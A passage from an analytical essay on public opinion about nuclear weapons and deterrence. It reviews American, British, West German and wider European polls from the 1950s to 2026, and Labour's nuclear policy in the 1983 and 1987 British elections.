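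Deterrence theory was probably not the main cause of the fall in concern, since most of that fall had taken place two years before McNamara's speech. Boyer himself thinks the public understood nuclear strategy about as well as a medieval peasant understood theology. His evidence that the theory calmed people comes from a political scientist and a business magazine, not from polls. The interviews of 1946 show that Americans could have picked up a cruder version of the idea much earlier, but if they did, they also held it during the alarm of the late 1950s, when it did not calm them.

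The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, offered a rival explanation. He argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, and called this "psychic numbing". Boyer finds the idea suggestive but objects that it cannot explain why concern rose, fell and rose again. If numbing were a permanent habit of mind, people should have been as numb in 1959 as in 1969.

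So the quiet of the late 1960s is poor evidence that Americans had come to support deterrence, since many had turned their attention to other things. Campaigners needed an argument about the Soviet Union to persuade people who believed in deterrence, but they first had to give people who had stopped thinking about the bomb a reason to think about it again. Public inattention also suited the government, which could keep building weapons as long as nobody objected.

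### The Freeze and distrust of the Soviet Union

By 1982 Americans were thinking about nuclear weapons again. Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults in late October and November for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, and a quarter of them named war or the arms race as the country's biggest foreign policy problem. In the previous survey, in 1978, so few people mentioned war that the Council did not report the figure separately.

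Interviewers asked about "a mutual, verifiable freeze on nuclear weapons". Over half of the public said the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets also agreed to stop. Only minorities wanted the country to stop, or to keep building, regardless of what the Soviets did. A strong majority wanted a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree", and far fewer shared the Reagan administration's view that the United States should build more weapons first. Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze higher, at 77%, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. She also found that the typical American opposed a unilateral freeze.

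At about the same time, according to *Public mood* (Yankelovich and Doble, 1984), Americans had come to think that their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. They also deeply distrusted the Soviet Union. When the Chicago Council asked people how warmly they felt towards 24 countries, the Soviet Union came last, eight degrees lower on the "feeling thermometer" than in 1978. People who expected a nuclear war to kill them, and who also thought the Soviets would exploit any advantage, had good reason to refuse to stop building the weapons unless Moscow stopped too.

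People could also think nuclear war unwinnable without rejecting deterrence, which works only if the other side thinks war is unwinnable too. Yankelovich and Doble concluded from the surveys that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control, and reported that Americans no longer saw the Soviets in black and white terms. But a defender of the arsenal could still have agreed with everything said about survival and argued that this was why nobody had attacked.

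Distrust of the Soviet Union also affected what people thought of the campaigners. The polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White telephoned 1,019 registered voters for TIME on 8 and 9 December 1982, a month after the Freeze had won votes in eight states. It found that 39% agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, a charge TIME called totally unsupported. Only 32% saw the Freeze as a genuine grass-roots movement, compared with 38% in June, and 54% thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before. If 77% of the public supported a mutual freeze and 39% thought the movement's leaders were dupes, at least 16% must have liked the proposal but suspected the people making it. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different polls.

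TIME's poll also included one of the few questions from these years that mentioned protection. In October, 71% had said that the United States had "enough nuclear weapons to protect ourselves", but by December only 59% said so. Answering yes meant accepting that the weapons gave protection, while those who answered no presumably wanted more of them. People who thought that nuclear weapons protected nobody had no suitable answer to choose. The results are therefore better evidence of how large an arsenal people wanted than of their faith in deterrence, but they suggest that many people who saw no need for more weapons still valued the ones they had.

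The change was well outside the 4.5-point margin of error for comparisons between TIME's polls, and TIME credited Reagan with it. That explanation conflicts somewhat with Graham's finding that policy-makers seldom changed public opinion. But one shift over two months is weak evidence against five decades of surveys, and it may not have lasted. Perhaps Reagan could change people's opinions about how many weapons were enough more easily than their views of the Soviet Union or nuclear war.

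In the cases Graham studied, which ended in 1980, a popular president could defy a majority of 50% to 59%, but support of 70% to 79% was enough to make the political system act. By that standard the Freeze should have succeeded, yet the United States never adopted it. One likely reason is that most of its supporters attached a condition. Graham thought the influence of public opinion also depended on how well rival political groups understood and addressed its different sides. A president who opposed the Freeze could appeal to its supporters' own distrust of Moscow without having to persuade them that nuclear war was any less terrible.

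Most supporters of the Freeze also did not write to newspapers or politicians, join organisations or sign petitions, and Fiske found no sign that they expected such actions to make a difference. Even in the early 1980s they seldom thought about nuclear war. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third on average, and people in Chicago put it at a half. Fiske points out that a medical diagnosis with similar odds would upset most people considerably.

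The Pittsburgh figure of a one-in-three chance over forty years is roughly 10% a decade, five times the risk assumed by the citizen in the earlier example, who weighed nuclear war against Soviet domination. If nuclear war is twenty times as bad as Soviet domination and disarmament would halve the risk of it, the gain is 0.05 × 20C, or 1.00C. Giving up the weapons would then be the better choice unless it made Soviet domination practically certain. Yet most Americans rejected even a one-sided halt to building more. Perhaps they thought that acting alone would not reduce the danger of war, or would increase it, as Reagan's supporters argued, or perhaps they gave the pollster a number that played no part in their thinking. The polls don't show which explanation is right, and both were probably common.

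People who felt calm about nuclear war were not necessarily reassured by deterrence. Fiske describes preliminary research that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. "Deterrentists" thought nuclear war moderately likely and felt some worry and anxiety. "Romanticists" worried little because they trusted human goodness to prevent a war. Some fatalists were also not very anxious, though they thought that nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. A pollster who asked only about worry could easily have mistaken the romanticists and the fatalists for people who felt protected by deterrence.

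### Rating the benefits after the Cold War

In 1993 researchers at the University of New Mexico began a series of surveys that asked about the benefits of nuclear weapons as well as the risks. They telephoned random samples of American households and interviewed 1,301 people in 1993-94, 2,490 in 1995, 1,639 in 1997 and 1,483 in 1999 (Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Hughes, 2000, *Mass and Elite Views on Nuclear Security*). *Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments*, a later account of the project, adds results from 2001 and 2003. Sandia National Laboratories, which published the earlier reports, helps to design American nuclear weapons and had an obvious stake in the subject. But readers can judge whether the surveys were fair, because the researchers published their questions and scales.

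People rated the importance of each external benefit (a gain in security or influence abroad) from 0 ("not at all important") to 10 ("extremely important"). For deterrence in a future with more nuclear states, they rated effectiveness instead. Questions about domestic benefits (gains to the economy at home) used a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the mean scores.

| What people rated | Scale | 1995 | 1999 | 2003 |
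|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence in preventing nuclear conflict during the Cold War | 0-10 | 7.79 | 7.66 | 8.02 |
| US nuclear weapons in preventing nuclear attack today | 0-10 | 7.60 | 7.66 | 7.47 |
| Deterrence in future, if more countries get the weapons | 0-10 | 5.99 | 5.92 | 5.85 |
| Nuclear weapons in preserving America's way of life | 0-10 | 6.30 | 6.47 | 6.22 |
| Nuclear weapons for US influence over world events | 0-10 | 6.39 | 6.70 | 6.74 |
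| Nuclear weapons for US status as a world leader | 0-10 | 6.67 | 7.06 | 7.12 |
| Remaining a military superpower | 0-10 | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.32 |
| Agreement that the arsenal lets the US spend less on defence | 1-7 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| Economic value of defence industry jobs | 1-7 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 5.26 |
| Economic value of defence technology to other industries | 1-7 | 5.29 | 5.69 | 5.67 |

The researchers had expected Americans to value the weapons less after the Cold War, and were surprised to find no decline. They averaged the seven external items into an index from 0 to 10. In 2003, 58% of people scored between 7 and 10, and only 7% scored between 0 and 3. People also had a strong sense of danger. A similar index of the risks from other countries' weapons and from nuclear terrorism averaged 6.52 that year. People were less troubled by the risks of the American arsenal itself, such as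 accidents and unauthorised use. The average for those risks fell from 6.06 in 1993 to 4.93 in 2003.

Respondents rated deterrence highly, but the interviewers defined it narrowly, as stopping someone from using nuclear weapons against the United States through fear of nuclear retaliation. A score of 8 therefore means that people thought the weapons had helped to prevent a nuclear war. It does not measure whether they thought the weapons had prevented invasion or blackmail. The question closest to the old fear of Soviet domination was "How important have nuclear weapons been to preserving America’s way of life?", and the average answer was nearly two points lower. Quoting only the higher figure would overstate the public's faith in nuclear weapons.

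Eisenhower had turned to nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than a large army. In 2003 Americans thought the weapons had kept them safe, but on average they disagreed slightly that the arsenal allowed the country to spend less on defence. The domestic items together average 6.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, but this is weak evidence that people believed the arsenal brought economic benefits, because the questions about jobs and technology concerned the defence industry in general, most of which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The item on defence spending, the only one specifically about the nuclear arsenal, comes to about 4.8 when converted to the same scale.

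These surveys cannot show what Americans believed in 1962 or 1983. By 1993 people knew that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war, and they naturally gave the weapons some of the credit. They were also no longer weighing that credit against a daily fear of Soviet missiles. But Herron and colleagues found no evidence that people too young to have experienced the Cold War as adults valued deterrence any differently, so the high scores were not just an old habit among those who had lived through it. Nor did the belief depend on ignorance. *Public Perspectives on Nuclear Security* (Herron and Jenkins-Smith, 1998), which also covered 1997 surveys of scientists and state legislators, reported that deterrence was still highly valued and that people were pessimistic about getting rid of nuclear weapons.

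For campaigners, the most important result may be how strongly people's views on policy were related to the benefits they saw in nuclear weapons. In 1999 the interviewers asked how important it was for the United States to keep its nuclear weapons, again from 0 to 10. For each extra point on the index of external benefits, people rated this 0.87 points higher, and the index alone accounted for 37% of the variation in their answers. The index of risks from other countries' weapons accounted for only 3%, and people who saw more danger abroad were slightly keener to keep the American arsenal. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between these answers and the perceived risks of the American arsenal, taken alone.

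Part of the 37% comes from the way the questions were worded. Someone who has just called nuclear weapons important for American influence, status and safety is likely to say that keeping them is important, and the two answers may express a single attitude. The figure therefore explains less than it seems to. Even so, fear alone would not necessarily turn people against the weapons, because an American who feared other countries' bombs could easily conclude that the United States needed its own.

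The interviewers also asked how far people would cut the American arsenal if Russia made the same cuts and both sides could verify them. The two countries then had between 6,000 and 7,000 strategic warheads each. In both 1997 and 1999, the median answer was between 1,500 and 2,000. About 11% wanted no cuts, and about 20% would have eliminated the arsenal. In 1999, 84% agreed that even if all nuclear weapons could somehow be eliminated, it would be extremely difficult to keep other countries from building them again.

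## Opinion polls in Britain and Western Europe

British pollsters asked people directly whether nuclear weapons protected them, which American pollsters rarely did during the Cold War. In 1983 the first British Social Attitudes survey, an academic study, asked whether Britain's own nuclear missiles made it a safer or a less safe place to live. According to NatCen's *Role and responsibilities of government* (2023), a review of forty years of the survey, 60% said safer and 28% less safe. "Safer" led in every survey of the 1980s. Its smallest lead, 52% to 37%, came in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl reactor accident.

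We can't tell from these answers what people thought the missiles protected them from. In September 1980 Gallup asked whether having nuclear weapons raised or lowered the risk of a nuclear attack on Britain. *Attitudes to Nuclear Defence* (Coward, 1987), a doctoral thesis that gathers forty years of British polls, reports that 37% said it lowered the risk, 26% said it raised the risk and 27% saw no effect. But in the same month 67% told Gallup that Britain should not give up its weapons while other countries kept theirs. If the samples were alike, at least 30% of the public wanted to keep the weapons without believing that they made a nuclear attack less likely.

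Some of these people were probably thinking of invasion or blackmail, which the question left out. Others may have cared mainly about independence from the Americans. In June 1967, 69% disapproved of an American official's suggestion that Britain should give up its atom bomb and rely on the United States. When Gallup offered a choice of policies in May 1963, 39% wanted Britain to go on making its own weapons, 15% wanted a European nuclear force and 12% would have relied on the Americans. So two-thirds wanted some kind of nuclear protection, though they disagreed about whose, and only 23% wanted to give up nuclear weapons.

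### Support for disarming alone

In *Bruce's Tribe*, the peace campaigner Milan Rai collects 24 British polls from 1954 to 2015 that asked about unilateral disarmament or something close to it. Support ranged from 15% to 59%, with a median of 24%, and Rai reports that it fell below 20% in only three polls. The title refers to the fifth or more of the population that has apparently always agreed with Bruce Kent, who led CND in the 1980s.

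The questions varied a good deal, as this selection shows.

| Date | Pollster | What people agreed with | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | Britain should have nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances | 15% |
| September 1980 | Gallup | Giving them up is a good idea, whatever other countries decide | 21% |
| August 1986 | Gallup | It is a good idea to stop relying on them for defence, whatever other countries decide | 33% |
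| September 1986 | Gallup | Britain should stop relying on them for defence, whatever other countries decide | 44% |
| July 2006 | ICM, for CND | Britain should not replace them (after hearing that the £25 billion cost would build about 1,000 schools) | 59% |
| September 2009 | ComRes | The government should scrap Trident, given the state of the country's finances | 58% |
| September 2009 | YouGov | Britain should give them up completely (one of several policies on offer) | 23% |

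The two polls of September 2009 differ by 35 points, and opinion can hardly have moved that far within a month. ComRes reminded people that the country was short of money and asked only about the existing Trident system, so someone who wanted a cheaper nuclear weapon could have agreed to scrap it. YouGov asked which of several policies people favoured most, and its disarmament option meant having no nuclear weapons at all.

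The 11-point rise between the two Gallup polls of 1986 is harder to explain. The wording was almost the same, so some people may have changed their minds. But Gallup found only 29% in favour of giving up the weapons that December. This suggests that people found it easier to reject "relying on nuclear weapons for defence" than to give up the weapons altogether, since a country can rely on them less and still have some.

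Answers were much steadier when pollsters asked the same question each time. From 1983 to 1990 the British Social Attitudes survey asked whether Britain should "rid itself of nuclear weapons while persuading others to do the same" or keep them until it had persuaded others to reduce theirs. Support for the unilateral option stayed between 19% and 28%, and support for the multilateral one between 68% and 77%.

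Even among Labour voters, most preferred to wait for other countries to act. Labour fought the 1983 election on a promise of unilateral disarmament and lost badly. NatCen reports that 68% of Labour supporters chose the multilateral option that year and 29% the unilateral one. By 1987 the gap had narrowed to 52% against 44%. In both years, 90% of Conservative supporters chose the multilateral option. CND had thus persuaded a good part of the left but few other people.

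### Cruise missiles

Opinion on the American cruise missiles was much less stable. In September 1980, a Marplan poll found that 49% thought the government was right to accept them and 43% thought it was wrong. By autumn 1981, when women protesters were starting a peace camp at the Greenham Common air base, 59% opposed having American nuclear missiles in Britain, according to *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

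The government had regained a lead by the general election of June 1983, when voters supported the missiles by 48% to 38%. That November, just before the missiles arrived, people opposed them by 47% to 37%. Both results come from *Poll shows British distrust of Reagan*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press about a survey by National Opinion Polls (NOP) for the *Daily Mail*.

The United States had invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, weeks before the November poll. In the poll, 68% said the Americans would fire cruise missiles from Britain against the British government's wishes. 94% wanted a "dual key", meaning that a British officer would also have to authorise a launch, and 74% still thought this a vital safeguard if it cost a billion dollars. Women opposed the missiles by 52% to 29%, while men narrowly supported them.

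Many people were therefore objecting to American control. Coward notes that in February 1983, 37% said they would be more likely to accept cruise missiles under a dual key. In a British Social Attitudes survey that she dates to 1984, 48% thought American missiles made Britain less safe and 38% thought they made it safer. In that year's survey, 56% said Britain's own missiles made it safer. So at least 18% thought British missiles made the country safer but did not think American ones did. Campaigners could appeal to sovereignty to win these people's support against cruise missiles, but that argument also favoured a British bomb.

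Britain would control the Trident missiles itself, but people still disapproved of them by 56% to 25% in January 1983. A month later, 65% told Gallup that Britain should not give up its nuclear weapons if others kept theirs. Unless opinion had changed sharply in between, at least 21% of the public opposed the new weapon but wanted to keep the old ones. Cost may have been one reason. By September 1983, an NOP poll found 47% for Trident and 40% against, although the wording of the questions varied.

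Polls from 1983 also offer a rough test of whether anger about one weapon weakened support for deterrence in general. Between June and November, opposition to American cruise missiles rose by nine points and support for them fell by eleven. Between May and November, support for giving up Britain's own nuclear weapons rose from 20% to 23%, which is within the usual margin of error, but opposition fell from 73% to 67%, so there may have been a small effect. Still, most of those who turned against the American missiles did not go on to reject the British weapons.

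### CND, Julian Lewis and the same pollster

In September 1985 CND paid Gallup for a poll that seemed to show public opinion moving towards its position. In the poll, 46% opposed "a British defence policy based on the possible use of nuclear weapons" and 40% supported one. The following month Gallup carried out another poll for Policy Research Associates, a right-wing group directed by Julian Lewis that existed to oppose CND and similar organisations. Gallup asked 976 people whether Britain ought to keep its nuclear weapons "as long as the Soviet Union has them". 68% said it should, 26% said it should not and 6% did not know.

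Laurence (1985) reported in the *Daily Telegraph* that each side accused the other of slanting the question. Lewis complained that CND's wording implied that keeping nuclear weapons meant using them. Meg Beresford, CND's general secretary, replied that Lewis's wording emphasised the Russian threat, and denied that CND's was biased. Bob Wybrow, the Gallup director who organised both polls, thought neither question "grossly biased" but said there were "degrees of fairness". He said the words that mattered were "based on the possible use" in one poll and "Soviet Union" in the other.

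CND's result is consistent with an earlier Gallup poll. In May 1984, 50% opposed a policy "which depends on the possible use of nuclear weapons" and 39% supported it. Lewis's result agrees with most other polls of the decade. The two results are easier to reconcile than either side admitted. If 68% wanted to keep the weapons and 46% opposed a policy based on possibly using them, at least 14% of the public held both views. These people may have wanted the weapons only to prevent an attack, and may have preferred not to think about what would happen if one came.

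Deterrence must be based on possible use, because nobody fears a weapon that its owner will never use, so CND's question did describe British policy. But CND could not conclude that people who disliked the policy would prefer Britain to have no nuclear weapons. Lewis's question better described the choice that unilateral disarmament posed in 1985, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and British disarmament would not have removed them.

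The poll also asked whether Britain should remove the cruise missiles "whether or not the Soviet Union dismantles its SS-20 nuclear missiles". 35% said yes and 52% said no. Lord Chalfont, who led an all-party defence group in Parliament, took this as proof that the public had seen through CND's scaremongering once the missiles were safely installed. Perhaps some people had got used to them. But earlier polls had asked whether the missiles should come, while this one asked whether Britain should remove them unilaterally. Labour voters favoured keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons by only 49% to 44%.

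People also knew little about the policy they were judging. *Four out of five people oppose nuclear First Use* (Rai, 2022) cites an academic survey from the mid-1980s in which only 7% knew that Britain was prepared to use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that had not used any. This had been NATO doctrine since at least 1967. Deterrence is much more popular when it is limited to retaliation than when it includes first use, as government policy has. In a YouGov poll that Rai cites, 81% said first use could not be acceptable, but 54% supported using nuclear weapons in reply to a nuclear attack and only 20% opposed it. YouGov conducted the interviews between 14 and 18 April 2022, during the Russian invasion of Ukraine (YouGov, *Nuclear weapons and war*).

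### The persuadable middle

Hugh Berrington, a political scientist at Newcastle University, studied the British polls in 1989 and concluded that attitudes were "fluid, ambivalent and contradictory". He found that small changes in wording swayed people's answers. He saw no reason for unilateralists to despair or for their opponents to be complacent. Peace News uses his study to argue that, beyond the loyal fifth, campaigners face a very large middle group that they could win over fairly easily.

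Clements and Thomson, in *The ‘ultimate insurance’ or an ‘irrelevance’ for national security needs*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They reviewed academic surveys and commercial polls going back to the 1950s and found that only a minority ever supported unilateral nuclear disarmament. In the British Election Study, large majorities since 1964 had wanted to keep nuclear weapons in some form, and support for abolishing them peaked at 26% in 1997. On a question from the 1980s that the pollster MORI repeated in 2016, between 63% and 72% wanted to keep an independent deterrent each time. They also quote Berrington's own description of the British as a "conservative electorate" on this subject.

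The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Clements and Thomson mostly compare answers to the same question over time, which changed slowly. Berrington compared answers to different questions, which could be many percentage points apart. A person can consistently want to keep the bomb while Russia has one and still have no settled view on Trident, cruise missiles or defence policies based on the possible use of nuclear weapons.

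The difference between the lowest and highest results in Rai's list gives only a rough idea of how many people campaigners could have won over. If about 23% favour complete disarmament and 58% will agree to scrap Trident in hard times, then as many as 35% of the public might be in the middle. But that figure includes everyone who would like a cheaper deterrent, as well as people who only agreed with a reasonable-sounding remark about public spending. Peace News concedes that some questions of the 2000s "loaded the dice". Most people who chose the multilateral option in the 1980s were also open to disarmament, but they wanted other countries to reduce their weapons first. An argument about the horror of nuclear war would not by itself have met that condition.

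Indifference may explain some of the inconsistency. In 1983, at the height of the cruise missile protests, 30% of people named nuclear weapons among the most important issues facing Britain. RUSI reports that the figure fell to 18% in 1987 and 1.5% in 1991, then averaged about 1.5% until 2020. People who seldom think about a subject can be easily swayed in an interview, but they can change back just as easily afterwards. Persuasion experiments can separate the effect of an argument from that of a reworded question better than these polls can.

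### West Germany and the other host countries

West Germany was to receive Pershing II missiles as well as cruise missiles. In December 1979, NATO had decided to prepare to deploy them while negotiating with the Soviet Union about limits, a plan known as the double-track decision. In *The Federal Republic of Germany*, the political scientist Hans Rattinger examines German opinion on this and related questions up to 1983. Between 1976 and 1981, 50% to 58% of West Germans agreed that deterrence was the best way to prevent an attack from the East if the West had sufficient armaments, and at most 25% disagreed. But the question did not mention nuclear weapons, and Rattinger suspects that support would have been lower if it had.

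West Germans were much less willing to fight a nuclear war than to deter one. In October 1979, among people who considered the armed forces very important, 79% thought the country should in general defend itself militarily, but only 41% thought so if defence meant nuclear war on West German soil. Among those who thought the armed forces less important, the figure fell from 27% to 11%. Rattinger describes majority opinion as support for "pure deterrence" without the war-fighting ability that the strategy required. Many of those who answered both ways in the British polls seem to have held a similar view.

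In August 1983 one polling institute, the Institut für Demoskopie, put several questions about the missiles that produced very different majorities.

| Question | Closer to NATO's plan | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the double-track decision a good one? | 49% | 23% |
| Should Pershing II missiles come if Soviet SS-20s remain aimed at Western Europe? | 37% | 40% |
| Accept the missiles or leave NATO? | 46% | 22% |
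| Should the West take unilateral steps in arms control? | 37% (no) | 46% (yes) |

People could support the double-track decision because it included negotiations and still not want the missiles. In 1981, 55% opposed deploying them without parallel talks. In May of that year, only 9% could correctly describe what NATO had decided, and almost a third thought it was simply a Western arms build-up. In the same survey, 62% agreed that such matters were too complex for the average citizen and should be left to experts.

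Both sides could therefore quote polls in the autumn of 1983. *Say No* (Albertz, Albrecht-Heide and colleagues, 1983), an appeal to reject the missiles, claimed that polls clearly showed a great majority against deployment. The Institut für Demoskopie's figures do not support this, but Rattinger notes that results from another institute, Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, starkly contradicted them. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* said the demonstrators that October were trying to show that most West Germans opposed the missiles, despite the "ambiguity of opinion polls".

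By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made Moscow seem less dangerous, but attitudes to nuclear weapons were still hard to measure. Rattinger's *The Development and Structure of West German Public Opinion on Security Issues* analyses a survey of almost 2,000 people for the West German defence ministry. Asked to choose between nuclear deterrence and the immediate abolition of nuclear weapons, 51% chose deterrence and 47% abolition. The deterrence option included a reason, that conventional war in Europe would be more likely without the weapons. When interviewers had asked about that claim on its own earlier in the survey, only 26% agreed, about half the share who later chose the option containing it, while 41% disagreed and a third had no opinion.

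Campaigners might have reduced the fear of disarmament by proposing stronger conventional defence in its place. In the same survey, 64% preferred to abolish nuclear weapons and spend more on conventional defence, while only 28% wanted to keep the weapons and the current budget. Support for belonging to NATO stayed between 80% and 90% throughout the decade, so most West Germans evidently wanted protection but were open to getting it by other means. However, 45% also said that the country already spent too much on defence, so it is doubtful how many would have accepted the extra spending. The British gave a similar answer in May 1983, when 62% said they would prefer a defence policy that did not rely on nuclear weapons.

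Public opinion did have some influence on the outcome in West Germany. In 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl reluctantly agreed to retire the Pershing IA, an older missile that was obstructing a superpower agreement. According to Gassert's *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, he was giving in to public opinion at home and pressure from within his own government, rather than to international pressure as it seemed.

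Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands were to host cruise missiles too. Belgians had more faith in the Americans than the British did. In March 1982, according to Coward, 45% of Belgians had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the United States would deal wisely with world problems, and 30% had little or none. The British figures were 35% and 60%, and the West German ones 57% and 40%. This suggests that distrust of Washington was a bigger part of the argument in Britain than in Belgium, though the figures don't measure what Belgians thought of the missiles. Italians had long favoured disarmament by agreement. In February 1955, 80% approved of an East-West ban on making atomic weapons, as did 85% of West Germans and 71% of the British.

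### After the Cold War

The British had less reason to want nuclear protection after Soviet power collapsed, and at first fewer of them thought the country's nuclear missiles made it safer. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who thought so fell from 54% in 1990 to 45% in 1994. NatCen next asked the question in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the result, published in 2023, was 65%, the highest the survey had recorded. NatCen thinks the war may explain the rise but cannot be sure, because it had not asked the question since 1994. Support for higher military spending also rose, from 8% in 1990 to 42% in 2022.

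Among respondents who chose either unilateral or multilateral disarmament, 71% chose multilateral in both 1990 and 2022. As a share of all respondents, support for unilateral disarmament fell from 28% to 23% over that period and support for multilateral disarmament fell from 69% to 56%, probably mainly because the survey method changed. The 2022 survey was online and offered "neither of these" as an answer, which 17% chose. In earlier years interviewers recorded that answer only if people volunteered it, and no more than 4% ever did.

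In the 2000s, a Greenpeace poll in the countries on the continent that stored American nuclear weapons found that almost 70% of respondents wanted a Europe free of nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Policy at Odds with Public Opinion*. The question did not say whether Russia would also give up its weapons, so people who wanted mutual disarmament and people who wanted their own side to disarm first could both say yes.

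Since President Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, many Europeans have doubted whether the United States would defend them. In a YouGov poll published that year, 64% of French people and 55% of British people supported keeping their countries' nuclear weapons. The Miami Herald reported that 17% in France and 27% in Britain were opposed. Only 28% to 37% of Danes, Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Swedes wanted their own countries to develop such weapons. Support for hosting American weapons was lower still, at 19% to 29% across the countries surveyed, including Germany and Italy, which already host them. British support may partly reflect a belief that Britain's nuclear weapons are independent, which is only half true. Euronews' *Where do Western Europeans stand on nuclear weapons* (2025) points out that Britain makes its own warheads, but the United States holds and maintains the Trident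 missiles.

Few Germans wanted a German bomb or American bombs, but many still wanted nuclear protection. In June 2025 the pollster Forsa found that 64% supported a European nuclear umbrella independent of the United States, with support across age groups, regions and parties, according to Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025). Distrust of Washington, which had helped the campaign against cruise missiles forty years earlier, was now helping the case for a European deterrent.

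A larger poll from May 2026 found similar views on defence in general. *Home Alone* (Zerka and Kobzova, 2026), a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, draws on more than 18,000 interviews in 15 countries. Most people supported higher national defence spending, except in Italy, where opponents outnumbered supporters (European Pravda, *Most Europeans support increased defence spending*, 2026). Most also wanted to rely less on American weapons and more on European ones, according to DW. Buying European tanks or aircraft is a much smaller step than accepting French nuclear protection, so people who support the first may not support the second.

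President Emmanuel Macron has proposed a closer connection between France's allies and its arsenal, called "forward deterrence". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says this could include joint exercises and the deployment of French nuclear-capable aircraft. Experts generally think French and British weapons can add to the American umbrella but not replace it. If the aircraft go to allied countries, polls there may show whether people objected to American weapons in particular or to having any nuclear weapons nearby.

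## Elections, referendums and parliamentary votes

Votes can show how much people cared about nuclear protection, which most polls did not measure. Someone can tell a pollster that nuclear weapons keep the country safe without weighing that belief against jobs, prices and the party leaders, but at an election they have to, and they may decide that other things matter more. However, voters choose between whole parties, so someone who rejected a party that wanted to disarm may have done so because of its tax plans.

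### Labour in 1983 and 1987

Labour's manifesto for the British general election of June 1983 called for scrapping nuclear weapons, leaving the European Community and abolishing the House of Lords. It became known as "the longest suicide note in history", according to Vision of Britain's *1983 General Election* (1983). Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9% in 1979 to 27.6%. The Conservatives won 42.4%, and an alliance of the Liberals and the new Social Democratic Party won 25.4%, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Conservative Electoral Success (AQA A-Level History)*.

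Defence had rarely mattered much in British elections. In 1979 only 2% of people told Gallup that it had affected their vote. *British defence policy* (1987), an academic article on the end of the parties' consensus on defence, cites a 1983 poll in which defence ranked second to unemployment. The Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms, while their lead on defence issues in the 1970s had never exceeded 27 points. Among people who thought of leaving Labour, 42% gave defence as their main reason.

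Defence probably did not decide the election, though the article suggests it might have. Labour's share fell by 9.3 points. If defence caused 42% of that loss, it accounted for about 3.9 points. Even if all of those voters went to the Conservatives, keeping them would still have left Labour behind by 38.5% to 31.5%. The 3.9-point estimate may be too high, because people with several reasons for leaving a party may name the one in the news, or too low, because it leaves out anyone whom Labour's defence policy kept from switching to the party.

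The Falklands War probably did Labour more damage. In Ipsos' *The Falklands War*, the share of voters intending to vote Conservative rose from 33% on 14 April 1982, shortly after Argentina invaded the islands, to 51% in late June, just after Britain recaptured them. Labour's share fell from 34% to 24%. Labour had been level with the Conservatives for a time with much the same nuclear policy, since its conference had already turned to unilateral disarmament in 1980. But the war may also have made that policy less popular, because voters who had just watched British forces win had a new reason to value them.

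The split in the opposition vote is harder to separate from Labour's defence policy. The left-wing magazine Red Pepper argues that the Falklands were probably enough to win the election for the Conservatives, and that the split made their victory certain. But several of the SDP's founders had left Labour partly because of its defence policy. The Conservatives' share of the vote was slightly lower than in 1979, so on balance Labour's lost voters must have gone to the Alliance. The Alliance wanted to cancel Trident but keep Britain's existing nuclear weapons for the time being, so Labour supporters worried about disarmament could switch to it without voting for Margaret Thatcher.

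*The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) comes closer to measuring the effect of the nuclear issue because it studies how individuals voted. It concludes that Labour lost a considerable number of votes on balance because it was seen as hostile to nuclear weapons, which the electorate generally supported. But voters distinguished between having the weapons and controlling them, and the study argues that Labour could have reduced its losses, and perhaps even gained votes, by emphasising that Britain did not control the American weapons on its soil. That is plausible, given how many people wanted a British veto over cruise missiles. However, some people take their opinions from the party they already support, so loyal Conservatives who defended the deterrent may have voted Conservative for other reasons.

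Labour's divisions may have hurt it too. The more extreme of two defence resolutions at its 1982 conference passed by only 3,433,000 votes to 3,401,000. During the campaign James Callaghan, Labour's most recent Prime Minister, publicly rejected unilateral disarmament. A voter with no firm opinion about deterrence could still have doubted a party whose leaders disagreed about it in public.

At the party's conference that autumn, Lord Fenner Brockway, a veteran peace campaigner, denied that defence had done any damage. He argued that more people had supported ending Trident and cruise than supported Thatcher. This is true only if every Alliance vote counts as a vote against both weapons, but the Alliance had left its decision on cruise open.

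In the 1987 election, Labour kept its commitment to give up nuclear weapons, but its new leader, Neil Kinnock, combined it with support for NATO and stronger conventional forces. The Conservatives campaigned on strong defence and a growing economy. George Younger, the Defence Secretary, had told the party's 1986 conference that the Conservatives were "the only force that stands between Britain and disaster". One of their posters showed a British soldier with his hands up, over the words "Labour's policy on arms". The Conservatives won again, with 42.2% of the vote to Labour's 30.8%.

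Labour therefore gained about three points without giving up its policy. It might have gained more with a different policy, but the improving economy also helped the government. In a Harris poll in October 1986, the Conservatives led by only eight points on defence issues. This is not directly comparable with the 54 points of 1983, which concerned keeping nuclear arms, and the 1986 question was probably more favourable to Labour.

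### The Freeze on the ballot and in Congress

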